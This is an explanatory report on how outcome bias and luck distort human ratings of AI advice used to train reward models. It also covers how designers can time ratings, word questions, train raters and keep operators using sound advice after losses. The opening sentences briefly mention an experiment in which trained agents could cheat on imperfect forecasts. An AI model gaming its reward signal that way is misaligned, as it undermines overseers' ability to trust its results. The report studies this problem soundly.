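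That last figure probably overstates the drawback. Heath trained the agents for at most about 3,000 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. Still, the experiment shows that forecasts must be good enough for agents to learn the task from them, as well as unaffected by luck.

### A rule for choosing

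When to collect the rating depends on how many faults raters can catch by checking the reasons and how often the result would mislead them. A simple calculation can weigh the two.

Suppose half of an adviser's recommendations are sound and half are faulty. Before the result, raters approve all the sound ones and catch a share c of the faulty ones. After the result, they approve whatever succeeded. That is cruder than real raters, so it makes late rating look worse than it is when luck is strong. If sound advice fails with probability s and faulty advice succeeds with probability t, early rating makes fewer mistakes when

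1 − c < s + t.

In the television shop, a suitable product always meets the requirement and an unsuitable one never does, so s and t are both zero. Late ratings are always correct, and early ratings can be as accurate only if raters catch every false claim.

For option B, suppose faulty recommendations have a real chance of payment of 20% instead of the stated 40%. Sound advice then fails 60% of the time and faulty advice succeeds 20% of the time, so s + t is 0.8. Early rating is better as long as raters catch more than a fifth of the faulty recommendations. If only one recommendation in ten is faulty, early rating is better even if raters catch none, because late raters would mark so much sound advice as faulty.

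| | The result depends mostly on the advice | The result depends mostly on luck |
|---|---|---|
| **Raters can check the reasons** | Rate before the result, and use results to look for missed faults | Rate before the result, and keep the result from raters |
| **Raters cannot check the reasons** | Rate after the result, or after a simulated one if waiting is slow or harmful | Show many simulated results with tested odds, or find raters who can check |

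Where neither remedy in the last cell is available, the designer can only wait for enough independent results to average out the luck.

If the result is already public, a designer can still get ratings that the result hasn't influenced by asking raters who haven't heard it. Users who have acted on the advice will also send late ratings, so the system should record when each rating arrived and whether the user knew the result. If the reasons for the advice can be checked, a late thumbs-down should prompt a reviewer to look for a fault, and the original rating should change only if the reviewer finds one.

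## Choosing how to put the question to raters

Many people who rate advice already know how it turned out. A user may have lost money, for example, or a reviewer may have read the complaint. A designer who can't find raters unaware of the result can still choose how to present the advice, what instructions to give and how to word the question.

In their game about effort and luck, Brownback and Kuhn tried two simple remedies, and neither worked. Players who could control whether they saw irrelevant information about luck did not avoid it, and independent third parties still showed the bias when they made the judgement. It is therefore not enough to let raters choose to hide the result, or to hire neutral raters who still see it.

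### One answer at a time or two together

Sezer, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming the outcome bias*, found that rating two decision makers side by side increased outcome bias. Their participants judged a person whose fair intentions led to a bad result, a person whose selfish intentions led to a good one, or both together. The researchers had expected side-by-side rating to reduce the bias, which seems plausible because a rater who sees both people can compare what each was trying to do.

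| Experiment | What participants did | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evaluated one person or both | Results counted for more when participants judged both together |
| 2a | Rewarded or punished them | Those who judged one person gave more weight to intentions |
| 2b | Judged the value of dealing with them again | Those who judged one person gave more weight to intentions |
| 3 | Recommended, as third parties, how to allocate funds to investment managers | Results swayed recommendations less when participants judged managers separately |
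| 4 | Judged both people, in some cases after the researchers had drawn attention to their intentions | Drawing attention to intentions before revealing the results helped people overcome the bias |

Sezer and colleagues think the last experiment suggests that judging two people together makes it harder to attend to their intentions. Raters who compare options A and B could have a similar difficulty attending to the reasons. They can see at a glance that 50 points is more than nothing, but to compare the reasons they have to read two messages and check two calculations.

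Harvard investigators concluded that Francesca Gino, one of this paper's four co-authors, had committed research misconduct in other papers, which Gino denies. Many Co-Authors is a website where Gino's collaborators report who handled the data in their joint work. Zhang wrote there in 2023 that Zhang and Sezer had collected and analysed all the data for this paper and that only they had access to the files. Max Bazerman, the remaining co-author, also attests to this. The site doesn't record whether the data needed to reproduce the results are available, so a replication by another team would be valuable.

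The experiments concern whether people intend to be fair, which is different from whether a recommendation is sound. But raters of AI advice can face the same mismatch, where the better choice has the worse result. If clients try both options, there is a 48% chance that A pays and B fails. Nobody seems to have tested whether raters in such cases give more weight to results when they see two AI answers side by side than when they see them one at a time.

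Outcome bias arises only when raters know the results and the results differ. Raters make most of the pairwise ratings used to train language models before there is any result, so these experiments don't count against those ratings. If two answers both recommend B, they have the same result, so a rater can prefer one only for its reasons.

When the answers recommend different options and raters know what happened, the designer can have raters score the answers one at a time, with unrelated cases in between. The answer a rater scores higher then counts as that rater's preference. Both scores should come from the same person, since otherwise a harsh rater could decide the comparison. This method still produces the pairwise data that a reward model needs, but its effect on outcome bias is untested.

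### Telling raters to ignore the result

The easiest remedy is to give raters an instruction. Researchers have tested instructions on people who judge auditors, the accountants who check a company's books. Typically, an auditor approves the accounts, a fraud comes to light later, and someone must decide whether the auditor was negligent.

In an experiment reported in *Debiasing the Outcome Effect*, Clarkson, Emby and Watt (2002) found that warning people about the influence of results was only weakly effective. Two stronger instructions reduced the outcome effect significantly. One stressed that it is a mistake to use results in this way, and the other stressed how serious the evaluation was.

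Kadous (2001), in *Improving Jurors' Evaluations of Auditors in Negligence Cases*, started from the idea that jurors feel bad when they learn of a loss and treat the feeling as a sign that the auditor was to blame. Some participants received an instruction meant to discredit that feeling as evidence of blame. The outcome of the audit had no detectable effect on their judgements, which depended more on audit quality than other participants' judgements did. A published comment, *Discussion of "Improving Jurors' Evaluations of Auditors in Negligence Cases"* (2001), raised concerns about the theory, design and analysis.

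The greater attention to audit quality is an important part of Kadous's finding. An instruction that led raters to give all advice top marks would also close the gap between ratings of lucky and unlucky advice, but the ratings would be useless. A designer testing an instruction should therefore include some faulty advice and check that raters still mark it down.

Professional judges can also become less biased by outcomes. *The mitigation of hindsight bias in judges' evaluation of auditor decisions* (1997) reports that knowing about a bad result made judges harsher. With one of the remedies tested, their ratings were essentially the same as those of judges who had learned no result.

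These studies support giving raters a reason rather than just a warning, but they don't show how much bias an instruction would remove from ratings of AI advice. A designer can measure this with four groups of raters, two that get the instruction and two that don't, with one group in each pair rating advice after a win and the other after a loss. The sample size formula is the same as for comparing human and AI advisers. If the result normally shifts ratings by 0.6 standard deviations, the designer needs about 350 raters in total to detect an instruction that removes the whole shift and about 1,400 to detect one that halves it.

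For option B, an instruction that combines these ideas might read:

> A random draw decided whether B paid. The adviser could not have known how the draw would go, so the loss is not evidence that the advice was bad. You may still feel that it was. Please judge the advice by the odds and the client's goal.

Nobody has tested this wording. Raters who agree with it may still fail to follow it, since Aiyer and colleagues found outcome bias even among people who said results shouldn't count. The instruction is also wrong for advice whose reasons are hidden, where it could worsen the under-reaction to results that Grenier and colleagues found.

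### Telling raters that the advice was sound

Another option is to remove any doubt about the quality of the advice. Bachmann (2018), in *Can advisors eliminate the outcome bias in judgements and outcome-based emotions?*, tested this with students at the University of Zurich, whose pay depended on how well they invested. In each of four rounds, they chose among four investments, and the payoff was then high, neutral or low by chance. Half of the students, picked at random, chose alone, while the rest had a financial adviser who recommended the best investment and explained why it was better than the others.

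After each result, the students rated the quality of their decision and said whether they would decide the same way again. Those with an adviser also rated the advice. The Alliance for Lifetime Income's *Can Financial Professionals Help Clients Learn Better from the Outcomes of Past Decisions?* (2021) summarises the results.

| | Students who chose alone | Students with an adviser |
|---|---|---|
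| Rating of the reasoning after a low payoff | Lower than after a neutral payoff | The same as after other payoffs |
| Willingness to decide the same way after a high payoff | Rose | Rose |
| Willingness to decide the same way after a low payoff | Fell | Fell significantly more |

The explanation helped advised students accept that good advice had lost by chance. But a loss reduced their willingness to repeat the choice more than it did for students who had decided for themselves. Bachmann concludes that advisers can improve people's understanding of bad luck but may strengthen their emotional response to it.

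Part of the improvement may not reflect reduced bias. Students who chose alone couldn't be sure they had found the best investment, so a low payoff may have given them a fair reason to doubt themselves. The advised students had no such reason. Bachmann's best investment was also better by a criterion that many theories of rational choice share, not just by having a higher average. B isn't better than A by that criterion, because a cautious client could reasonably prefer A, so B's merits would probably be harder to explain to raters.

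Copying this remedy could also make ratings a poorer test of whether the advice was good, because raters who have been told it was optimal will probably just repeat that. It is better to give them independently checked odds and let them judge the advice themselves. Telling them the right answer makes sense in practice cases, which are meant to teach.

### The wording of the question

Bachmann's students gave different answers to "was it a good decision?" and "would you do it again?" after the same loss. A thumbs-down doesn't show which question a rater is answering. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points to many studies in which tiny changes in wording substantially alter people's answers. It also notes that an instruction such as "Evaluate whether this output is offensive" is too vague to show what kind of judgement the developer wants. "Rate this advice" is also too vague, because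 a rater could judge the reasoning, the result or the tone.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also used their delivery van game to test whether training or a better question could bring people's choices closer to a chosen standard. The standard was either the quality of the van's decisions, measured by regret, or the reward collected along the path. The table shows how often people's choices agreed with each standard in a comparison group and in a group the researchers had tried to steer towards it.

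| What the researchers changed | Agreement with decision quality | Agreement with reward collected |
|---|---|---|
| Showed each path's score on the standard | 55.9% → 75.8% | 48.6% → 75.3% |
| Trained people to apply the standard | 68.8% → 75.4% | 53.7% → 75.5% |
| Trained people in one game, then tested them in another | 72.9% → 72.6% | 60.0% → 86.3% |
| Changed only the question | 69.9% → 68.7% | 54.8% → 65.2% |
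| Changed only the question, in a game with luck | 65.9% → 61.2% | Not tested |

People's choices agreed no more with decision quality when they were asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?" than when they were asked "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" pushed them towards judging by reward. If the same holds for advice, carelessly asking raters how well things went could make their ratings worse, and even a careful question about the decision might do little by itself to improve them. Each group had only nine or ten people, so neither result is firm.

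In the game with luck, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked some people "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping to steer them towards a third standard that gives credit for where the van ends up. By one measure, their choices instead moved significantly closer to decision quality. Perhaps the wording led people to imagine themselves at the start, before the luck had played out. For the two gambles, a similar question would be "Which option would you recommend to a new client with the same goal, before the draw?" This might help raters set aside a known result, but the designer would have to test it, because Bachmann's students were less willing to repeat a sound choice after a loss.

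### Teaching raters a standard

Training raters had a larger effect than rewording the question. The trained group learned to calculate a path's "biggest possible final score", which is the score so far plus the most the van could still earn. They then practised choosing between paths, with an explanation after each answer, and saw examples of how not to choose, such as simply picking the path with the higher score so far. Their later choices agreed with the standard of decision quality 75.4% of the time, compared with 68.8% for untrained people. A model that learned from the trained group's choices also performed nearly perfectly more often.

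The gain of 6.6 percentage points is uncertain. The significance test treated the almost 500 choices in each group as independent, although only ten people made them. The researchers also excluded nine of the 19 untrained participants for failing checks of understanding or attention, compared with one of the 11 trained ones, so the groups may have differed in ways other than training.

The benefit to people's choices disappeared when they learned the standard in the van game and then rated paths in a new game about a spaceship. Those trained on decision quality found it harder to concentrate than those trained on reward and felt less able to work out the score, even though they agreed with their standard more. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the calculation tired them. The researchers suggest, but have not tested, teaching people to judge decision quality by intuition instead.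 So a developer who trains raters on gambles can't assume that the lesson will carry over to medical or legal advice.

Copying the training directly would also teach raters to show outcome bias when decisions involve chance. The van's moves in those experiments involved no luck, so the biggest possible final score was a correct measure of the decision. In a gamble, that score depends partly on luck. For option B, it is 150 if the option pays and zero if it fails. Raters should instead learn to calculate a gamble's average gain before the draw, which is 60 points for B whatever happens.

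Practice cases for raters of AI advice should include some sound advice that turned out badly and some faulty advice that turned out well. If all the good examples end well, raters could pass the training by looking only at the result. The final test should use unfamiliar subjects, because the training on decision quality failed to transfer to them.

Showing people a score as they choose may be an easier aid (first row of the table). People who saw each path's regret agreed with that standard 75.8% of the time, compared with 55.9% for those who didn't, even though nobody told them to use the number. Each group had about 40 people. Real advice rarely comes with a known regret score, but when the odds are known, a form can show each option's average gain beside the advice. The developer needs to calculate that figure independently of the adviser.

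### Making faults as easy to report as approval

Even a well-trained rater may take a shortcut if the form makes one answer more work than another. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and planted the errors. Some participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while others also had to enter the right one.

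Those who had to enter the right figure rejected fewer suggestions, whether correct or wrong, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68%, compared with 66%), but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors. Four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong. With a different mix of correct and wrong suggestions, the same shift towards approval could do more good or more harm.

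Rating advice should take the same amount of work whichever answer the rater gives. If only a low score requires an explanation, some raters will probably give a higher one to avoid writing it. That could hide outcome bias, because raters who want to mark advice down for a loss may decide that it isn't worth the trouble. The ratings would then look fairer even though the raters' judgement hadn't improved.

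Two other changes had no clear effect. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of participants did not improve accuracy, though it may have been too small or too hard to win. Whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong also made no difference. This second result is weak evidence about algorithm aversion, because participants had to notice the early errors themselves.

People caught 82% of mistyped figures, such as those with two digits confused, but only 31% of errors they could find only by understanding the rules for counting emissions. People with more negative views of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Raters of the gamble might likewise spot a multiplication error but miss that B doesn't suit a client with a debt due that evening. A separate question about the client's goal would at least direct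 their attention to it.

### A sample rating form

The form below is for the choice between A and B when the rater hasn't heard the result or can wait until a later screen to see it.

| Screen | What the rater reads or answers | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The advice | "The client wants the highest average gain. A has an 80% chance of paying 50 points. B has a 40% chance of paying 150. We have checked these odds. The adviser recommends B because its average gain is 60 points, compared with 40 for A." | In part. Drawing attention to intentions before the result helped in Sezer and colleagues' experiment. They did not test odds or AI advice. |
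| 2. The reasons | "Is the arithmetic right? Does the recommendation fit the client's goal? Write one sentence to explain each answer, whether it is yes or no." | No. Beck and colleagues' findings support asking for equal work. |
| 3. The decision | "Given what the adviser could know, how good was this recommendation, from 1 (very poor) to 7 (very good)?" The form then locks the score. | In part. Investors who set rewards before the result gave lucky and unlucky agents almost the same. Nobody has tested the lock on AI advice. |
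| 4. The result | "A random draw has settled the choice. B paid nothing, which happens six times in ten." | No. |
| 5. Satisfaction | "How good was this result for the client, from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good)?" | In part. A separate score for the result did not by itself keep ratings of the decision free of bias. |
| 6. Missed faults | "Did the result reveal a fault that you had missed? If so, describe it." | No. |

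Only the score from the third screen should go into the reward model, because raters give it before they see the result. In the earlier investment experiment, people who saw the result first still gave lucky decisions more credit, even though they scored the decision and the result separately. The fifth screen lets raters record their disappointment, and the sixth sends any fault they report to a reviewer, as happens with a late thumbs-down.

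Raters who already know the result need a different version. The form should ask at the start whether they know it and keep their scores separate. They should see one piece of advice at a time, with the odds still on the screen and an instruction that explains why the draw is not evidence. The lock can't protect their scores, so the developer should keep measuring how much wins and losses change those scores.

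The lock also can't make raters notice a fault. A developer can test whether they do by planting errors in some of the messages, such as swapped probabilities or a recommendation that ignores the client's debt, and counting how many of those messages the raters mark down on the third screen.

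## Keeping operators on sound advice after a loss

A rating form can keep luck from distorting a model's training data, but it doesn't bring back an operator who followed good advice, lost, and stopped asking for it. Researchers have tested several ways to keep people using an algorithm that sometimes errs. Most of the experiments measured use, and only some measured accuracy.

### Letting people adjust the advice

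Operators who expect a system to make occasional mistakes may accept it more readily if they can step in when they suspect one. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016) by asking people to predict how well real school pupils had done in a mathematics test. They told everyone that a statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose them over their own, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

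A second experiment varied how far people could adjust the model's forecasts. Almost as many chose the model when the limit was 2 percentiles (68%) as when it was 10 (71%). People seem to have wanted some control over the forecasts, but not necessarily much.

Two other teams found the same effect. Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021) used share prices in *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, and Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) used hourly bicycle rentals in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*.

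| Experiment | Participants | Largest change allowed | Chose the algorithm when they couldn't change it | Chose it when they could |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, laboratory | 288 | 10 percentiles | 32% | 76% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, online | 816 | 2 percentiles | 47% | 68% |
| Gubaydullina and colleagues | 157 | €5, on a share worth about €100 | 44% | 69% |
| Bohlen and colleagues | 280 | 50 bicycles | 51% | 74% |

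Accuracy improved too, mainly because more people used the algorithm. In the bicycle experiment, the average error fell from 128 to 110. The model alone was off by about 80, so most people would have done better by following it unchanged. In the share price experiment, small changes barely reduced accuracy. People who chose the adjustable algorithm were off by €13.52 on average, compared with €13.40 for the unadjusted one and €18.28 for people who relied on themselves.

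But in all four experiments people chose before they had seen the algorithm err. A third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues is closer to an operator's situation. Its 818 participants made ten forecasts, learned how far off they had been on average, and then picked a method for ten more. More than 80% kept using the model in some form. However, everyone was offered an adjustable version at that point, so the experiment can't show how many would have abandoned the model without one. Limiting the changes did improve accuracy, since people who were offered limited changes made smaller errors than people who were offered unlimited ones.

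Letting people adjust forecasts also makes them more willing to use a human's, so it isn't a remedy for algorithm aversion in particular. In a further experiment, the option to make small changes raised the share of people who chose a human's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and the share who chose an algorithm's by about the same amount, from 46% to 69%. People may simply dislike committing to any advice they can't change.

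Letting people control what goes into the algorithm may also help. Gubaydullina and colleagues let a third group decide how much weight the algorithm gave to market sentiment, and 58% of that group chose to use it. That share was not significantly higher than the 44% who chose it with no control, or significantly lower than the 69% who chose it when they could adjust its output, so it is unclear which kind of control works better.

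A buyer for a chain of shops can easily change a recommended order by 5%, but a choice between option A and option B can't be adjusted slightly. If the client could split the stake and put a tenth of it on A, the average gain would fall from 60 points to 58, still far better than the 40 from abandoning the advice. Under a tight limit, though, an operator who notices that the adviser has swapped two probabilities can't fix the recommendation with a 5% change, and needs a separate way to reject it and report the fault. Dietvorst and colleagues likewise warn that tight limits may not help when people know something important that the algorithm doesn't.

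### Showing how the algorithm works

Bohlen and colleagues also tested whether people would accept a model more readily if they could see how it worked. Half of their participants saw charts of how the temperature, the time of day and four other factors raised or lowered the forecast. Of those who had to decide whether to use the model, 64% chose it with the charts and 60% without them. The margin of error on that difference is about 14 percentage points, so the charts could have made people either more or less willing to use the model. The average error was slightly smaller with the charts (109 bicycles against 116), but this could also be due to chance (p = 0.09).

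The charts described the model in general, and people saw them before they had a particular forecast to judge. If an adviser shows the odds and the multiplication behind each recommendation, operators can check them when they decide. This experiment didn't test that kind of adviser.

### Presenting the algorithm as the usual choice

In the admissions experiment by Tariq and colleagues, participants read about errors and then said which method they would recommend for the future. They judged an algorithm's errors more harshly than a human's, but the gap was smaller when algorithms were the established method, which the description also called standard in 85% of the field and essential to the organisation. In a second scenario, a human or algorithm inspecting loudspeakers missed 12 of 30 faulty ones.

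| Share who still recommended the one that erred | Humans were the usual method | Algorithms were the usual method |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, admissions | 10.8% | 19.3% |
| Human, admissions | 55.5% | 18.0% |
| Algorithm, loudspeakers | 6.0% | 30.7% |
| Human, loudspeakers | 48.3% | 7.2% |

The description eliminated the gap in the first scenario and reversed it in the second, mostly by making people less favorable toward the human. Even when the algorithm was the usual method, fewer than a third of people recommended it after it made errors.

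Accuracy couldn't improve in this study because the scenarios were imaginary and didn't establish whether the human or the algorithm was better. The same description would protect an old but poor system just as well, and it would be dishonest for a new one. An overseer with a new system could make its advice the normal first step in each decision, but whether that softens the reaction to a loss is untested.

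### Showing improvement and keeping score

Many people believe that humans learn from mistakes and algorithms don't. Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Watch Me Improve*, tested whether evidence to the contrary would help. Their 452 participants estimated how many calls a call centre would receive, saw an adviser's estimate, and could then revise their own. The researchers measured reliance as

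(final estimate − first estimate) / (adviser's estimate − first estimate).

Someone who first estimates 5,000, is advised 5,400 and settles on 5,100 has given the advice a weight of 25%. People gave a program they had never seen at work an average weight of 75%. The weight was only 40% after eight practice rounds in which the program's errors stayed at around 5.5%, but 64% after eight rounds in which its errors shrank from 12% to 4.5%.

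People trusted the improving program more, even though its average error was larger (6.3%). This was reasonable, because its large errors came early and by the last few rounds it was at least as accurate as the other program. Berger and colleagues report how much weight people gave the advice, but not whether the advice improved their final estimates.

This measure is appropriate when a developer has fixed a real fault. After a loss on option B there is nothing to fix, and a message that the system "has learned from its mistake" would lead the operator to think the recommendation was a mistake. Many systems also don't change between updates, so for them the message would be false after any loss.

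When a loss is due to bad luck, feedback over many cases is a better remedy. In Filiz's experiment with 40 rounds of share price predictions, the algorithm made the best possible use of the available information, so it was wrong only by chance. The 143 participants knew its success rate was 70%. After each round they saw what they had earned and what they would have earned by always following the algorithm. They used it for 25% of their predictions in the first five rounds and 51% in the last five. Most of the increase came in the first half of the experiment.

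If people's own guesses were right half the time, that change would raise their success rate from about 55% to 60%. Always following the algorithm would have raised it to 70%, so people still missed much of the benefit even after 40 rounds of evidence. Everyone received the feedback, so some of the change may also have come from practice or fatigue.

Feedback on a single case can do harm. An exploratory analysis in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that trust and performance generally rose as people saw results. But when following the AI had made their answer worse, people trusted it less in the next case and made larger errors. An overseer can reduce this effect by showing the running score next to the latest result, as Filiz did.

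The running score should also cover the recommendations that operators rejected. In Neuroscience News' *Learning Bias, Not Distrust*, the decision researcher Francis de Véricourt suggests that some people wrongly override machines because they learn only from whether the machine's predictions were correct, not because they distrust machines as such. They also need to see whether their overrides helped.

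### Stating the error rate in advance

An operator will take the first loss as a sign that something is broken if they expect a perfect system, but not if they know beforehand how often sound advice fails.

The best support for this comes from forecasts usually issued by people rather than AI systems. Joslyn (2021), in *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions*, reports that numerical probabilities in weather forecasts, such as a 30% chance, increased people's trust and helped them tell when they needed to take precautions. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, found that such numbers also reduced the damage done by a wrong forecast. *Uncertainty Communication* likewise reports that when inflation missed a central bank's forecast, people's expectations held up better if they had seen a fan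 chart, which shows a range around the central figure.

Stating an error rate can also lower trust that is too high. In a lie detection task in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people who didn't know how accurate an AI was expected it to be right about 60% of the time, whether it was weak or strong. That estimate was about right for the strongest system but too high for the others.

Operators have to understand the number. In interviews for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to ordinary users, almost everyone understood a percentage of correct answers, but many struggled with a margin of error. "Wrong in about two cases out of ten" is therefore more likely to be understood than a range in percentiles.

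Any accuracy figure given to operators also has to be true. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) describes earlier research in which a high stated accuracy raised people's trust, but less so once they had seen a lower accuracy in practice. False confidence about single cases does lasting damage. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), people bet on whether an AI's answers were right, and they bet less after the researchers included one to nine confidently wrong answers. After about 25 further cases, they were getting better again at telling when the AI was right, but they still bet too little and earned less as a result.

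Even a true and simple success rate may not be enough to persuade people to follow an algorithm. Filiz's participants had to answer a test question about the 70% success rate, and still ignored the algorithm three times out of four at the start. The rate may be most useful to an operator as a benchmark for later results.

### When a run of errors warrants a review

Suppose a system is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance of ten correct answers in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the system has an 89% chance of making at least one error in ten cases. It has a 32% chance of making three or more. The next table compares these figures with those for a system that has deteriorated and is now right only 60% of the time.

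| Errors in ten cases | Probability if the system is right 80% of the time | Probability if it is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 89% | 99% |
| 3 or more | 32% | 83% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 62% |
| 5 or more | 3% | 37% |

Exactly three errors should barely change an operator's mind, because the healthy system is about as likely to make them (20%) as the deteriorated one (21%). The deteriorated system is nearly eight times as likely as the healthy one to make exactly five. If the operator initially saw a 10% chance that the system had deteriorated, five errors would raise it to about 46%, which is high enough to justify asking for a review but not yet high enough to stop using the system.

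An operator who asks for a review after five errors will seldom raise a false alarm but will miss most real declines. Asking after four catches more declines but also leads to more unnecessary reviews. An overseer can avoid this trade-off by pooling cases. In 50 cases, a healthy system makes 16 or more errors only 3% of the time, while the deteriorated one does so 90% of the time.

The ten cases have to be fixed in advance, for example as the first ten of each month. Operators who start counting at the first error will see three or more errors in ten cases 56% of the time, even if nothing is wrong. If 100 operators each follow a healthy system ten times, about three of them will see five or more errors by chance. These three are likely to complain the loudest, so the overseer should look at everyone's cases before concluding that they are right.

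The limit must also be based on the odds of the advice in question. Recommendations like option B fail six times in ten on average even when the adviser does everything right, so five failures in ten are fewer than expected. At those odds, the probability of nine or more failures in ten is about 5%, so nine would be a sensible point for a review.

Counting results over many cases is only for losses with no visible cause. One case is enough to act on if the adviser has swapped two probabilities or forgotten the client's debt, or if the loss is so serious that nobody could accept a second one while waiting for better statistics.

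### When use ought to fall

Measures that keep operators following good advice can also keep them following bad advice. *Perfection Not Required?* (2021) describes an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people who saw an automated system err came to distrust it. Reading an explanation of why the system might err prevented this, but it also made people rely on the system when they shouldn't have.

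Suppose operators disagree with a system in 100 cases, and some measure makes them follow it in an additional 20% of these cases, whether the advice is sound or not. If 80 of the recommendations are sound, operators follow 16 more sound ones and 4 more unsound ones. If the system then deteriorates until only 40 are sound, the same measure makes them follow 8 more sound ones and 12 more unsound ones. Judged by use alone, the measure would look equally successful in both periods, because operators follow 20 more recommendations in each.

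Presenting the algorithm as the usual choice increases its use whether or not the advice is good, because it gives operators almost no information about the quality of the advice. Letting operators adjust the output has nearly the same problem. It made people more accurate in those experiments because the algorithms were better than the people. The same increase in use would have made people less accurate if the algorithms had been worse than they were.

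A true error rate, a running score and a real record of improvement help operators tell a good system from a bad one, because all three would look worse for a worse system. But they don't help operators judge an individual recommendation. For that, operators need reasons they can check themselves, or odds that vary from case to case and match how often the advice succeeds, as in Joslyn's weather forecasts. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports that people trusted an AI's accuracy more when its stated confidence was well calibrated than when it was too low or too high, so giving accurate odds need not drive users away.

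An overseer should therefore begin by giving operators the odds, the reasons and the score, and also let them adjust the system's output only while reviews continue to show that it outperforms them. If a review shows that accuracy has dropped, the overseer should tell operators the new error rate immediately and let them use the system less.
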